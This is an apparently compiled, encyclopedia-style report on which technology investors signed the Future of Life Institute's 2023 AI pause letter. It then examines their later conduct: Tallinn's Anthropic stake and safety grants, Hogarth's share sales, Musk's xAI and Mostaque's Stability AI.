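# Technology investors who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments

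## What the letter asked and which investors signed it

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then the newest language model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The letter is dated 22 March 2023. Press coverage began about a week later, and on 29 March Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. A year later, Anthony Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024) put the number above 30,000.

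Some of the signatories had financed AI companies, and a few ran one. Judging whether they acted on what they signed requires knowing what the letter asked and of whom. It also requires knowing who really signed, which is less clear than a public list makes it seem.

The two most prominent investors who signed the letter, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk, had other ties to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014 that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. FLI employs more than 35 people in the United States and Europe and calls itself the world's oldest and largest AI think tank. Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, is one of FLI's co-founders. He was also an early investor in the AI laboratory DeepMind, according to SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025). Musk's foundation was a major donor to FLI.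 Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* at first described it as the primary donor and later carried a correction.

### The demands

FLI's main demand was that "all AI labs" pause immediately. The pause had to be public and verifiable and apply to every key actor. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols had to be strict enough that any system following them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

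FLI also wanted developers to work with governments on new regulatory authorities, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarking, auditing and certification, and legal liability for harm caused by AI. It wanted public funding for technical safety research and institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption it expected.

The letter asked for a narrow pause. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published on 31 March, explains that FLI did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on the market. The pause was meant for "a very small pool of actors" able to train a system beyond GPT-4. The letter does not say how to measure whether a system is "more powerful" than GPT-4. The FAQ suggests using the total computation in a training run as a proxy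 for power and pausing runs above some threshold, but it gives no figure. This vagueness made no difference to most companies, which were far below any such threshold, but a lab close to it could dispute whether the pause applied.

Nothing in the letter concerns investors. It does not ask shareholders to sell, funds to stop backing AI companies, or directors to use their votes to slow a lab down. Its closest reference to finance is a passage on public money for safety research. FLI also wanted work to continue on making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and trustworthy, which somebody would have to pay for. An investor could therefore sign the letter, keep every share and go on funding most kinds of AI company without contradicting it.

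According to the FAQ, FLI's staff, not the investors, drafted the letter after consulting AI experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The other signatories learned of it only when FLI asked them to sign. Taken literally, this includes Tallinn, although the FAQ does not mention him and a co-founder's role is hard to judge from outside. FLI also conceded that not every signatory agreed with the letter completely. A signature therefore shows support for the pause but is weaker evidence that the person accepted each argument for it.

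### How FLI checked the signatures

The letter appeared on social media before FLI's embargo ended, and people began adding names that were not their own. Brandon Gorrell, writing for the news site Pirate Wires, found Sam Altman and Bill Gates at the top of a version that circulated during the embargo. Altman runs OpenAI, so his signature would have meant he was asking his own company to stop. Aguirre, a senior officer of FLI, told Gorrell that both signatures were fake and that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting. Altman's name reappeared after the embargo lifted, and the rapper Ja Rule's name also appeared.

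Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, drawing on the Guardian, reports other fake signatures in the names of Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on Twitter that he did not support the letter. On 30 March, Fortune (2023) reported that nobody from OpenAI had signed and that FLI was still vetting new signatures.

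In response, FLI stopped displaying new signatures but kept collecting them. It announced this in a notice above the list, adding that it had independently and directly verified the signatures "near the top". FLI also states in the FAQ that everyone at the top of the list is genuine. It doesn't specify in either place where the top ends, so these assurances may not cover several of the investors, who are listed hundreds of places down.

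The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says that every signature it publishes on an open letter passes an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a staff review. "Verified" means that FLI has also been in direct contact with the person or that the person has declared the signature publicly online. This explanation covers FLI's general practice and doesn't mention the pause letter. The fake names of March 2023 are reason not to assume that the same filters were working in the letter's first days.

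The reported signature totals also differ. Reuters reported more than 1,800 signatures on 31 March, while FLI claimed in its FAQ of the same date that over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors had signed, more than 3,300 people in those two groups alone. Journalists probably counted the names on display while FLI counted those it had collected, though FLI also kept updating the FAQ after that date. The total later fell by 1,895, from 33,705 in a copy of FLI's page that Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* stored on 23 February 2026 to 31,810 on FLI's page in August 2026. Late removal of duplicates and false entries would explain such a drop, but FLI gives no reason on the page.

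### The investors on the list

FLI's page links to a full list of signatories. Two copies made by other people preserve the names from the letter's first days. One is a Google Groups post with the letter's title, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The other is a blog post, *List of Signatories in the Letter*, with entries numbered up to 1,341, about 4 per cent of the total in August 2026.

Seven investors, counting Musk and the AI executive Emad Mostaque, appear on both copies. The descriptions, slightly shortened, come from the list, and the positions come from the numbered blog post.

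| Name | Description on the list | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | CEO of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter | 3 |
| Emad Mostaque | CEO, Stability AI | 8 |
| Jaan Tallinn | Co-founder of Skype, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and FLI | 10 |
| George Godula | Chairman of Web2Asia, startup investor, previous FLI donor | 321 |
| Huub Heijnen | Venture partner at Lionheart Ventures; co-founder and CTO of Causative Labs | 328 |
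| Jeff Huber | Founder, Triatomic Capital; formerly of Google | 470 |
| Ian Hogarth | Co-author of the State of AI Report | 650 |

Signatories wrote their own descriptions and chose what to include. Musk, Tallinn and Hogarth had all put money into AI companies, but their entries don't mention it. Hogarth is listed only as co-author of an annual review of the field. Other signatories named a fund in their entries, among them Vishal Maini of Neural Ventures, Samir Kumar of Turing Partners and Alex Denner of Sarissa Capital. They were evidently investors of some kind, but the list doesn't show whether any of them had backed a company capable of training a model beyond GPT-4.

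The evidence of signing is strongest for Musk and Mostaque. Gorrell reports that Krystal Hu, a Reuters journalist, confirmed both signatures during the confusion over fakes, and both names are in the part of the list that FLI vouched for. Tallinn is also in that part, at number 10, and a forged signature of FLI's own co-founder is unlikely to have stayed on its website for long. The IET, a professional body for engineers, also named Tallinn in its news report on the letter, but this adds little because the report seems to be based on a hurried reading of the list. It calls Bengio and Russell DeepMind researchers, while the list places Bengio at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and Russell at Berkeley.

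The evidence that Godula, Heijnen, Huber and Hogarth signed is mainly their entries on the list. Two details lend slight support: Godula claimed to have given money to FLI, which FLI could check against its own records, and Logan Sullivan, the chief executive of Heijnen's company Causative Labs, appears five places above Heijnen. But the lower part of the list contains errors. The blog post *List of Signatories in the Letter* describes Elias Sundqvist, two places below Hogarth, as "Retired Senator; Board Member, American Academy of Science; PhD Stanford", a description that belongs to the former US senator Timothy Wirth at number 330. Craig Peters, the head of Getty Images, appears at both 13 and 68, and the same four academics appear at 252 to 255 and again at 263 to 266.

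The two copies also differ on Adrian Marin Gheorghe, co-founder of an angel-investment platform, who is number 497 in the blog post but absent from the Google Groups copy of *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The list was therefore changing as people copied it. This doesn't make Hogarth or Huber especially doubtful, but it does mean that someone listed so far down only probably signed, and that their own public statement would be better evidence.

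A name's absence from the two early copies of the list proves much less than its presence, because some thirty thousand signatures came later. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who, like Tallinn, invested early in the AI company Anthropic, is on neither copy. He could have signed later, but on this evidence his conduct cannot count as that of a signatory.

### What would count as acting on the letter

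FLI asked labs to pause training but asked nothing of shareholders, so the two should be judged by different standards. Mostaque ran Stability AI, known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, when he signed. Musk belongs in the same group because of xAI, which develops the Grok models. Both should be judged by whether their companies trained a system more powerful than GPT-4 during the six-month period, which ran from 22 March to 22 September 2023, counting from the letter's publication. A training run already under way would count, because FLI asked labs to pause immediately.

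This is the only test that comes directly from the letter, and it is easy to pass. According to FLI, very few organisations could train such a system. A company that lacked the chips or staff kept to the pause without giving anything up, so its compliance during those six months is weak evidence of its owner's sincerity.

The company's later conduct is more revealing, although the letter is less useful for judging it. The letter asked for a pause of at least six months. FLI expected the governance work to take "longer than 6 months", and the safety protocols that the pause was meant to produce had no deadline. No pause took place, and a year later Aguirre wrote that the AI companies had, if anything, sped up. A signatory who then set out to build a frontier model, one at or near the most capable of its time, broke no promise in the letter. But joining what the letter calls a "dangerous race"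 while the safeguards it asked for were still missing calls for an explanation.

For Tallinn, Hogarth and the others who only held shares or managed funds, the questions have to come from the letter's reasoning. Did they put new money into companies building frontier models after signing? Did they use any influence their stake gave them, such as a board seat or a vote, to argue for caution? Did they sell their stakes? Did they give money to safety research, or campaign for the kind of regulation FLI wanted?

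Of these acts, new investment counts most heavily against a signatory, because a company can spend the money on larger training runs. Selling old shares is harder to interpret, because the buyer takes over the stake and the company keeps the money it originally raised. Gifts and campaigning come closest to what the letter requested, although it addressed those requests to governments. Influence is the hardest to assess, because an investor who argues for restraint in a private meeting leaves no public trace and is often the only witness.

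Signatories can also fairly reply that the pause was meant to be collective. In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) supposed that the labs wanted to stop but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve it. Someone who believes this can want all the labs to stop together but see little use in one stopping alone, much as a person can favour a higher tax without voluntarily paying more. The reply works well for an investor who merely kept old shares. It works less well for one who put new money into a frontier lab, because rivals with fresh capital are a large part of the pressure FLI described.

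## What the signatories invested in before and after the letter

Tallinn is the clearest example of a signatory who kept old shares. He invested in two leading AI laboratories long before the letter, and most of the profit came after it.

### Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn was an early backer of DeepMind, founded in 2010, and sat on its board, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023). Google bought DeepMind in 2014, nine years before the letter. Tallinn later offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI and met its staff regularly, but put no money into the organisation.

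Jaan Tallinn's largest known AI holding is in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Dario Amodei and others left OpenAI to found the company, and in 2021 Tallinn led its Series A, its first large round of outside investment. The round raised $124 million in total, and Tallinn's own contribution was presumably smaller.

Accounts differ on who approached whom. According to Semafor, Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard Amodei was leaving OpenAI. According to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), a Russian-language article based on Forbes, Amodei was looking for investors in early 2021 and approached Tallinn among others. If Forbes is right, Anthropic had other people to ask, so it is less certain that the company depended on Tallinn's money.

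Lead investors often get a board seat, but Tallinn chose not to take one at Anthropic. He argued instead for Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher whom he trusted to represent his worries. Without a seat, Tallinn could advise the company but had no vote on what it trained. Within weeks of the letter, it was clear that his influence was limited, as neither Anthropic nor the other labs he had funded had signed it. Tallinn told Semafor that he was disappointed. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company has a policy of not signing petitions.

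Press accounts of Tallinn's fortune trace it to this early investment and mention no purchase of shares in a frontier lab after March 2023. But a later purchase could easily have gone unreported, because he invests through private companies. Baltic News' *Paper* names three of them: Ambient Sound Investments, Metaplanet Holdings and Soft Park Investments.

### What Anthropic's listing did for Tallinn

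Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever*. The valuation is fully diluted, meaning it includes shares that employees and others have a right to but have not yet received. The shares ended their first week at $88.91.

The most detailed estimates of Tallinn's wealth come from Äripäev, an Estonian business newspaper that ranks the country's richest people. One of its earlier lists put his wealth at €644 million. In September 2026 the newspaper counted his Anthropic stake for the first time and raised its estimate to €10.3 billion, according to *В портфеле лидера ТОПа самых богатых есть инвестиции и в другие крупные* (2026) in Деловые ведомости, its Russian-language sister paper. Much of the increase therefore reflects a change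 in what the newspaper counted. By the morning Anthropic's shares began trading, the estimate had reached €15.5 billion, according to Деловые ведомости's *Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic* (2026).

These totals cover everything Tallinn owns, although his Anthropic stake makes up most of them, according to Äripäev. At about 0.9 euros to the dollar, €15.5 billion is roughly $17 billion. Even if all of it were Anthropic stock, he would own only a little over 1 per cent of the company. *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years* (Faisal, 2026) puts the stake alone at about $18 billion but gives no source, so the lower figure is safer.

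Even that figure is rough. The newspaper raised its estimate by half between September and November, but the offer price was only about 41 per cent above what investors had paid in May. A fortune held entirely in Anthropic shares and valued at the May price would have grown by only that much, so the newspaper must have changed something else as well, perhaps a discount it had applied while the shares were hard to sell.

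Whatever the exact sum, nearly all of it accrued after Tallinn signed the letter. Press reports in spring 2023 valued Anthropic at about $4.1 billion. Its value reached $183 billion in September 2025, according to Anthropic (2025), and $965 billion in May 2026, according to *Anthropic stock*, a page run by Forge, a marketplace for private shares. From $4.1 billion to $1.5 trillion is a 366-fold increase. Early shareholders gained less than that because Anthropic kept issuing new shares, which reduced their percentages. If those issues halved an early investor's percentage, each old share still rose about 180-fold, and a stake worth $17 billion at the listing was worth less than $100 million when Tallinn signed.

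Tallinn's Anthropic shares gave him a growing financial interest in the success of a frontier lab while he was asking frontier labs to pause. This required no further investment from him, and holding the shares gave Anthropic no new money.

Published accounts of the listing report no sale or transfer by Tallinn. According to *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026), the public offering raised $93.5 billion and Anthropic kept $91.6 billion, which leaves $1.9 billion for existing shareholders who sold. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article written with a bot and based on the final prospectus, puts that amount at about $2 billion. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, says the company and its seven co-founders raised the money and does not mention Tallinn. Even if Tallinn had been the only seller, he could have sold only about a ninth of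 a $17 billion stake in the offering.

Shareholders could also sell outside the offering. Dina also reports that early staff sold $25 billion of stock, far more than the offering could include. American rules generally require a prospectus to name directors, senior executives and holders of more than 5 per cent of a class of voting shares, so a passive investor with about 1 per cent could sell or give away shares without being named. In December 2026, when Tallinn told the BBC that AI training should stop, Dina (2026) still called him an Anthropic investor in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*. He has probably kept most of his stake, but nobody has published proof.

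The stake gives Tallinn little formal power. According to Zinner, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote, and the ordinary shares carry the remaining 49.9 per cent. That vote elects only three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees receive no stake through it, elects the other four. Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of the stock and Google 13.4 per cent, but their shares carry no general vote. Tallinn could not vote down a training run even if every other ordinary shareholder joined him.

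### Ian Hogarth

Hogarth sold his Anthropic shares. In June 2023, less than three months after the letter, he became chair of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute and then the AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the conditions of his appointment in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, so his record is the best documented of any investor on the list.

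Four of Hogarth's investments fell directly within the taskforce's work: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Conjecture is a London company that works on AI safety, and Lakera sells security software for AI systems. By February 2025 he had sold his shares in all of these except Stability AI, and he had arranged not to profit personally from that holding. He had also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company, although the department considered it outside the taskforce's scope.

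The department fixed the sale prices of his shares at their level in June 2023, when he took the post, so that he could not profit from later events, including any he might influence as chair. The register does not give the size of his holdings, the dates of the sales or the buyers.

The cost of this rule can still be estimated for $1,000 of Anthropic stock at the June 2023 price. The estimate assumes that Anthropic was worth $4.1 billion at that time and that Hogarth sold in February 2025, the latest date the register allows. A funding round announced in March 2025 valued the company at $61.5 billion, 15 times as much. If new share issues had by then cut an early holder's percentage by a third, the stock would have been worth about $10,000 on the open market. Hogarth would have received $1,000 and given up about $9,000. An earlier sale would have cost him less, because the price had risen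 less.

Selling the stock cost Hogarth far more than the pricing rule did. Under the assumptions used for Tallinn's stake, the same $1,000 of stock would have been worth about $180,000 at the listing. Nobody could have known that in 2023, and he might have sold before the listing anyway.

Hogarth's sales are limited as evidence about the letter because a government job required them, for the stated purpose of avoiding a conflict of interest. He might have kept every share if nobody had offered him the job. But he was free to turn it down, and he gave up a large possible profit to do public work on the dangers the letter described.

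He also remained a general partner at Plural, a European venture capital firm. Plural could still invest in AI, but the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology required him to recuse himself from the firm's decisions about buying or selling stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope. He also had to give up any direct economic interest in those companies, unless he was only a minority passive investor in a pooled fund. The same agreement barred him from government purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and from sharing non-public information with outside businesses.

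Hogarth's directorships in the register include Oriole Networks, which develops optical networking for AI data centres. Oriole trains no frontier models, but faster links between chips make large training runs easier. The register was last updated in February 2025, so it would not include any shares in an AI lab that Hogarth has bought since.

### Elon Musk

Musk had more control than either man. He had been an early investor in DeepMind and one of OpenAI's founders. He registered his own AI company, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March 2023, 13 days before the date on the letter. In April, Business Insider reported that he had bought about 10,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, for a project at Twitter. He announced xAI on 12 July, with a small team recruited from leading AI labs.

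All of this fell before or during the six-month period, but none of it broke the letter's terms, because xAI had no system more powerful than GPT-4. Its first model, Grok-1, came out in early November 2023, about six weeks after the period ended. xAI did part of the training within the period and finished in October, but by its own figures the model was weaker than GPT-4. Grok-1 scored 73 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, against GPT-4's 86.4 per cent, and about 63 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems, against GPT-4's 92 per cent.

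Musk therefore complied with the letter's exact terms, though a company with only a few months' work behind it could not have overtaken GPT-4 anyway. Any company that far behind would also have gained from a pause by the leaders, since the letter left followers free to catch up. This does not prove that Musk signed for that reason, but the registration date makes it hard to argue that he started building a lab only after the call for a pause had failed.

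What followed was a rapid expansion:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | xAI raises $6 billion at a valuation of $24 billion |
| August 2024 | xAI releases Grok-2, which scores 87.5 per cent on MMLU |
| September 2024 | xAI starts up Colossus, a computing centre in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia chips |
| December 2024 | xAI raises another $6 billion |
| March 2025 | xAI merges with X, formerly Twitter |
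| January 2026 | xAI raises $20 billion |
| February 2026 | SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, takes over xAI |

Seventeen months after the letter, Grok-2 became the first xAI model to outscore the original GPT-4 on that exam. The six-month period was long over by then, but the shared safety protocols FLI wanted still did not exist. Musk founded and ran xAI, and could have decided against building a larger computing centre.

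Since the merger, xAI's work has been backed by a much larger company's finances. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, at a valuation of $1.765 trillion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Rockets and satellites account for part of that value, and not all the money was for AI. But at the end of Anthropic's first week of trading, SpaceX was still one of six American companies worth more than Anthropic, as Dina reported. Musk now controls one of the companies best able to pay for the training he had wanted paused.

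### Emad Mostaque

Mostaque's company, Stability AI, kept releasing models throughout the six-month period. In April 2023, four weeks after the letter, it published StableLM, two language models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In July it released Stable Diffusion XL, a new version of its image generator, and in September it released Stable Audio, which makes music and sound effects from written descriptions.

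None of these came near GPT-4 in general ability. The most capable language model Stability AI offered in those months, later named Stable Beluga 2, was a version of Meta's Llama 2 that Stability AI had trained further. Most of the model's training computation and ability came from Meta.

Stability AI stayed within the letter's limits without visibly changing its plans, so its compliance is poor evidence of restraint. Mostaque resigned as chief executive in March 2024, so the company's later decisions are not part of his record.

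### The other investors, and FLI itself

It is not established whether Jeff Huber, George Godula or Huub Heijnen owned part of a frontier lab before or after March 2023. The signatory list gives their firms, but this is not enough to tell, since venture firms invest in many kinds of company and a partner may have no personal stake in a given deal. Their conduct therefore cannot be used as evidence of whether the investors who signed were sincere.

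Tallinn has implied that FLI itself has held shares in AI companies, but this is unconfirmed. If so, the organisation that wrote the letter stood to profit from the industry it wanted to pause, and readers in 2023 would have had good reason to want to know. FLI's tax returns are public, but such returns can group investments by type without naming each company. Settling the question would take a statement from FLI or an itemised list of what it owned.

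## What they gave to AI safety

Tallinn's gifts are much better documented than his shares. He publishes a yearly total and lists individual grants on his website, and the fund that handles many of them publishes its own lists. His early investment in Anthropic should be counted separately from his gifts because the shares made him a billionaire, although Forbes.kz presents the investment as part of his funding of AI safety.

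### Tallinn's five-year pledge

*Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (2020) committed him to a minimum amount of giving for 2020 to 2024. For each year from 2021 to 2024, the minimum was 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, the cryptocurrency of the Ethereum network. Only endpoint grants counted towards it, meaning grants that reach the organisation doing the work rather than money held by an intermediary.

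Fortune (2020) reported that he kept most of his wealth in cryptocurrency, so the link to ether suited his finances. He would owe more if the price rose and less if it fell. Using the year's lowest price was the most lenient version of the formula, because a brief crash could cut the minimum for the whole year.

Jaan Tallinn had committed to giving 20,000 times ether's lowest price in 2024, which was $2,100, for a total of $42 million. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025) reports $51 million in endpoint grants, plus $2 million for administration and philanthropic software.

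| Year | Lowest price of ether | Minimum under the pledge | Endpoint grants reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | not stated | about $2 million | $4.3 million |
| 2021 | $718.11 | $14.4 million | $22 million |
| 2022 | $993.64 | $19.9 million | $23 million |
| 2023 | $1,190.03 | $23.8 million | $44 million |
| 2024 | $2,100.00 | $42 million | $51 million |

Tallinn gave more than the minimum he had pledged every year, for a total of about $144 million against roughly $102 million pledged. The 2020 minimum is inferred from *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview* (2021), where he wrote only that he had given about twice what he owed. The 2021 total includes $1.9 million for organisations that pass money on to others. He conceded in *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (2022) that some of this probably should not count, but he would have been well above the minimum without any of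 it. His smallest margin relative to the minimum was in 2022, when he gave about 16 per cent more than he owed, according to *Jaan Tallinn's 2022 Philanthropy Overview* (2023).

Tallinn made the pledge about three years before the pause letter, so keeping it is not evidence that he was responding to the letter. In 2023, the minimum rose by only $4 million, but his grants rose by $21 million. When a reader asked about his interests under *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* (2024), he replied that the top priority should be to "(quickly!) slow down the extinction race". The timing is consistent with his signing the letter and then giving more money to the cause. But he wrote in 2022 that he was running a large charitable project which he might report retroactively, so part of the increase may be older spending.

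His donations over five years total less than 1 per cent of the roughly $17 billion his Anthropic stake was worth when the company listed. That comparison is harsh, because the shares were worth far less in those years and were hard to sell.

No successor to the pledge is known. When Tallinn published the 2024 results, he declared the pledge concluded and said he would keep giving. He had already made more than $4 million in endpoint grants in the first quarter of 2025. When a reader asked whether he had a plan for giving the rest away before advanced AI arrived, Tallinn said he had none because he was unsure how soon that would be. He added that even with two years' notice, it would not be obvious what to spend the money on.

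By February 2026 he had not posted his 2025 total on LessWrong, the forum where he announces these results. He usually posts it in April or May, so it may have appeared since. The best figures for 2025 come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), through which he makes many of his grants.

### How the S-process divides the money

SFF chooses recipients through the S-process, short for "simulation process", rather than having Tallinn simply pick them. His grants are therefore a less direct sign of his own views than an ordinary donor's.

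Several evaluators, whom SFF calls Recommenders, first study the applications. Each evaluator draws a curve for every applicant, estimating how much good another dollar would do depending on how much the applicant has already received. The curves normally slope downwards, because a group's first $100,000 may keep it open while its tenth pays for something less urgent. The evaluators then discuss the applications and revise their curves. Meanwhile, the funder draws a curve for each evaluator, showing how much he values letting that person direct the next dollar. Software then hands out the budget in small steps. At each step, it picks the evaluator whose curve from the funder is highest and gives the money to the applicant for whom that evaluator thinks it would do the most good.

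In a simplified example of the process, a funder has $50,000 to allocate in steps of $10,000. Two evaluators, Anna and Ben, assess three applicants. The numbers below are the value each evaluator sees in an applicant's first, second and third $10,000.

| Evaluator | Policy group | Laboratory | Training course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10, 8, 3 | 6, 4, 2 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Ben | 3, 2, 1 | 9, 5, 2 | 7, 4, 1 |

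The funder values Anna's successive choices at 10, 8, 6 and 4, and Ben's at 9, 5 and 3, so Anna goes first. She funds the policy group, which she rates at 10. Her second choice is worth 8 to the funder and Ben's first is worth 9, so Ben goes next and funds the laboratory. Anna goes third and funds the policy group again.

She also directs the fourth step, since 6 is more than 5. A third grant to the policy group is worth only 3 to her. Ben has already given the laboratory its first $10,000, so she counts the next $10,000 as its second, which is worth 4 to her, and gives the laboratory the money. Ben directs the last step and funds the course, which he rates at 7. The policy group and the laboratory end up with $20,000 each and the course with $10,000.

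If Anna had divided the whole budget alone, the course would have received nothing. One enthusiastic evaluator is enough to get an applicant funded, even if the others see little value in it.

This happened on a much larger scale in 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, was expected to receive $1.607 million. The Freedom Track, a panel of three evaluators, recommended $1.561 million of that. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, were evaluators in the same round but on a different panel, which recommended only $46,000 for MIRI.

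Tallinn is still responsible for the result. He sets the weights, and in 2025 he could also adjust the final amounts. A grant he disliked could have been approved, but only because he chose to defer to the person who wanted it.

### The 2025 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $34.33 million in grants in 2025, more than the $10 million to $20 million it had expected, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). It expected to pay out slightly more, $34.92 million, because some applicants had received early grants larger than the final recommendation. Twelve evaluators took part, six on the Main Track and three each on tracks for fairness and freedom.

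About $9.7 million of this was conditional. Under a new scheme, Tallinn promised to match outside donations to an organisation up to a set amount, and applicants who accepted such terms got a boost in the software's ranking. He described it as an experiment to help applicants raise money more widely, because competition for SFF's funds had become intense. If no outside donors had contributed, the round would have cost him about $25 million.

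*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts AI's share at about $29.4 million, or 86 per cent. Its author sorted 89 recipients by reading their websites. Biosecurity came second with about $2.6 million. These were the largest grants to groups working mainly on AI:

| Organisation | Recommended | Part conditional on matching | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
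| AI Futures Project | $2.035 million | $500,000 | Forecasts and scenarios of AI development |
| AI Policy Institute | $1.635 million | none | Opinion polls and policy advocacy |
| MIRI | $1.607 million | $1.392 million | Argument for an international halt |
| Palisade Research | $1.133 million | $928,000 | Demonstrations of dangerous AI behaviour |
| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | $1.022 million | $22,000 | Policy research |
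| PIBBSS | $1.014 million | $994,000 | Safety research and fellowships |

The middle column changes the picture for MIRI. Only $215,000 of its money was certain, and the rest depended on what other people gave.

The round covers only part of Tallinn's giving in 2025. He has said that about half of his philanthropy does not appear on SFF's page. The $4 million from the first quarter may include early payments from the same round, so adding it could count some money twice. Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026) credits him with helping to direct about $150 million to more than 300 projects through SFF over a longer period. That figure overlaps heavily with the yearly totals he reported under the pledge.

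### How much could bring about a pause

Neither SFF nor the forum analysis separates policy work from technical research. In a rough sort of SFF's list by each organisation's main activity, about $10.7 million was for 21 groups that work mainly on AI policy, law or political advocacy. They include the AI Policy Institute, RAND's centre, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI legislation. About $8.1 million more was for 12 groups that try to influence the public or governments through forecasts, journalism, demonstrations, support for whistleblowers and similar work. These include MIRI, Palisade and the AI Futures Project.

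Policy work received a little over a third of the AI money on the narrow count and nearly two thirds on the broad count. Much of the remainder paid for technical research and training, including $919,000 for the research group FAR AI and $706,000 for a group studying how to align complex systems. Some grants, such as the $548,000 recommended for METR, are hard to classify. METR measures what AI models can do, and a government would need such measurements to enforce a limit on capability.

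Most of the policy money went to groups that mainly want safety testing, transparency rules, legal liability or better security at AI companies, rather than a pause of the kind the letter called for. These aims match the letter's wider list of demands quite well, but some of the groups would oppose a halt. RAND's centre and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which was in line for $572,000, both study controls on advanced chips. Such controls come closer to a limit on training. MIRI is the recipient that most clearly wants training stopped. PauseAI, a campaign group founded to demand a halt, is not on SFF's published list, but it may not have applied, and the list covers most but not all of the round's grants.

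The change in Tallinn's giving from 2024 to 2025 counts in his favour. In SFF's 2024 round, the AI Policy Institute received $142,000 and MIRI received $54,000. Their 2025 sums were about 11 and 30 times as large, though most of MIRI's depended on matching. Tallinn was also an early supporter of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of a race to superhuman AI. A commenter on his 2024 overview thanked him for much of the help that got the project started.

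The evaluators judged that good projects remained when Tallinn's money ran out. The Survival and Flourishing Fund published their recommendations beyond what he had funded in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), hoping that other donors would step in.

More spending would not necessarily make AI safer. Tallinn has said that SFF's evaluators often debate whether a project would do good or harm. This worry could easily apply to technical research, since a method that makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell.

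### His priorities and a critic's objection

Tallinn also publishes a list of the work he most wants to fund. Its proposals for restricting AI include liability laws, labelling requirements, committees that can veto dangerous projects, certification of data centres, speed limits on AI and a global off-switch.

In a discussion on LessWrong, a critic told Tallinn that these measures would put little real pressure on AI companies. Labelling would inform the public but would not stop a reckless company. Liability laws had once looked promising, but industry lobbying had since made them harder to pass. Veto committees would give false comfort, because supposedly independent boards and safety institutes had repeatedly failed to restrain the companies they watched over. The critic found the remaining proposals too complicated and feared that companies could publicly accept them while weakening them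 from within. The critic thought Tallinn would do better to fund local coalitions against new data centres and their tax exemptions. These groups already had the support of residents and environmental organisations and could use existing law.

Tallinn replied that the list was more than a year old and "in bad need of an update", and that he had passed the criticism to the people drafting a new version.

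The critic has a good case on speed, because a campaign against a building site can begin at once, while a global off-switch needs agreement between governments that distrust each other. But blocking one data centre may only move it elsewhere, and the letter asked for a pause that outsiders could verify. Certified data centres and enforceable speed limits would help them do so. Tallinn's priorities are therefore consistent with the letter he signed, and in places go beyond it. But they are only what he would like to fund, so his grants are better evidence of what he did.

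### Musk and the other signatories

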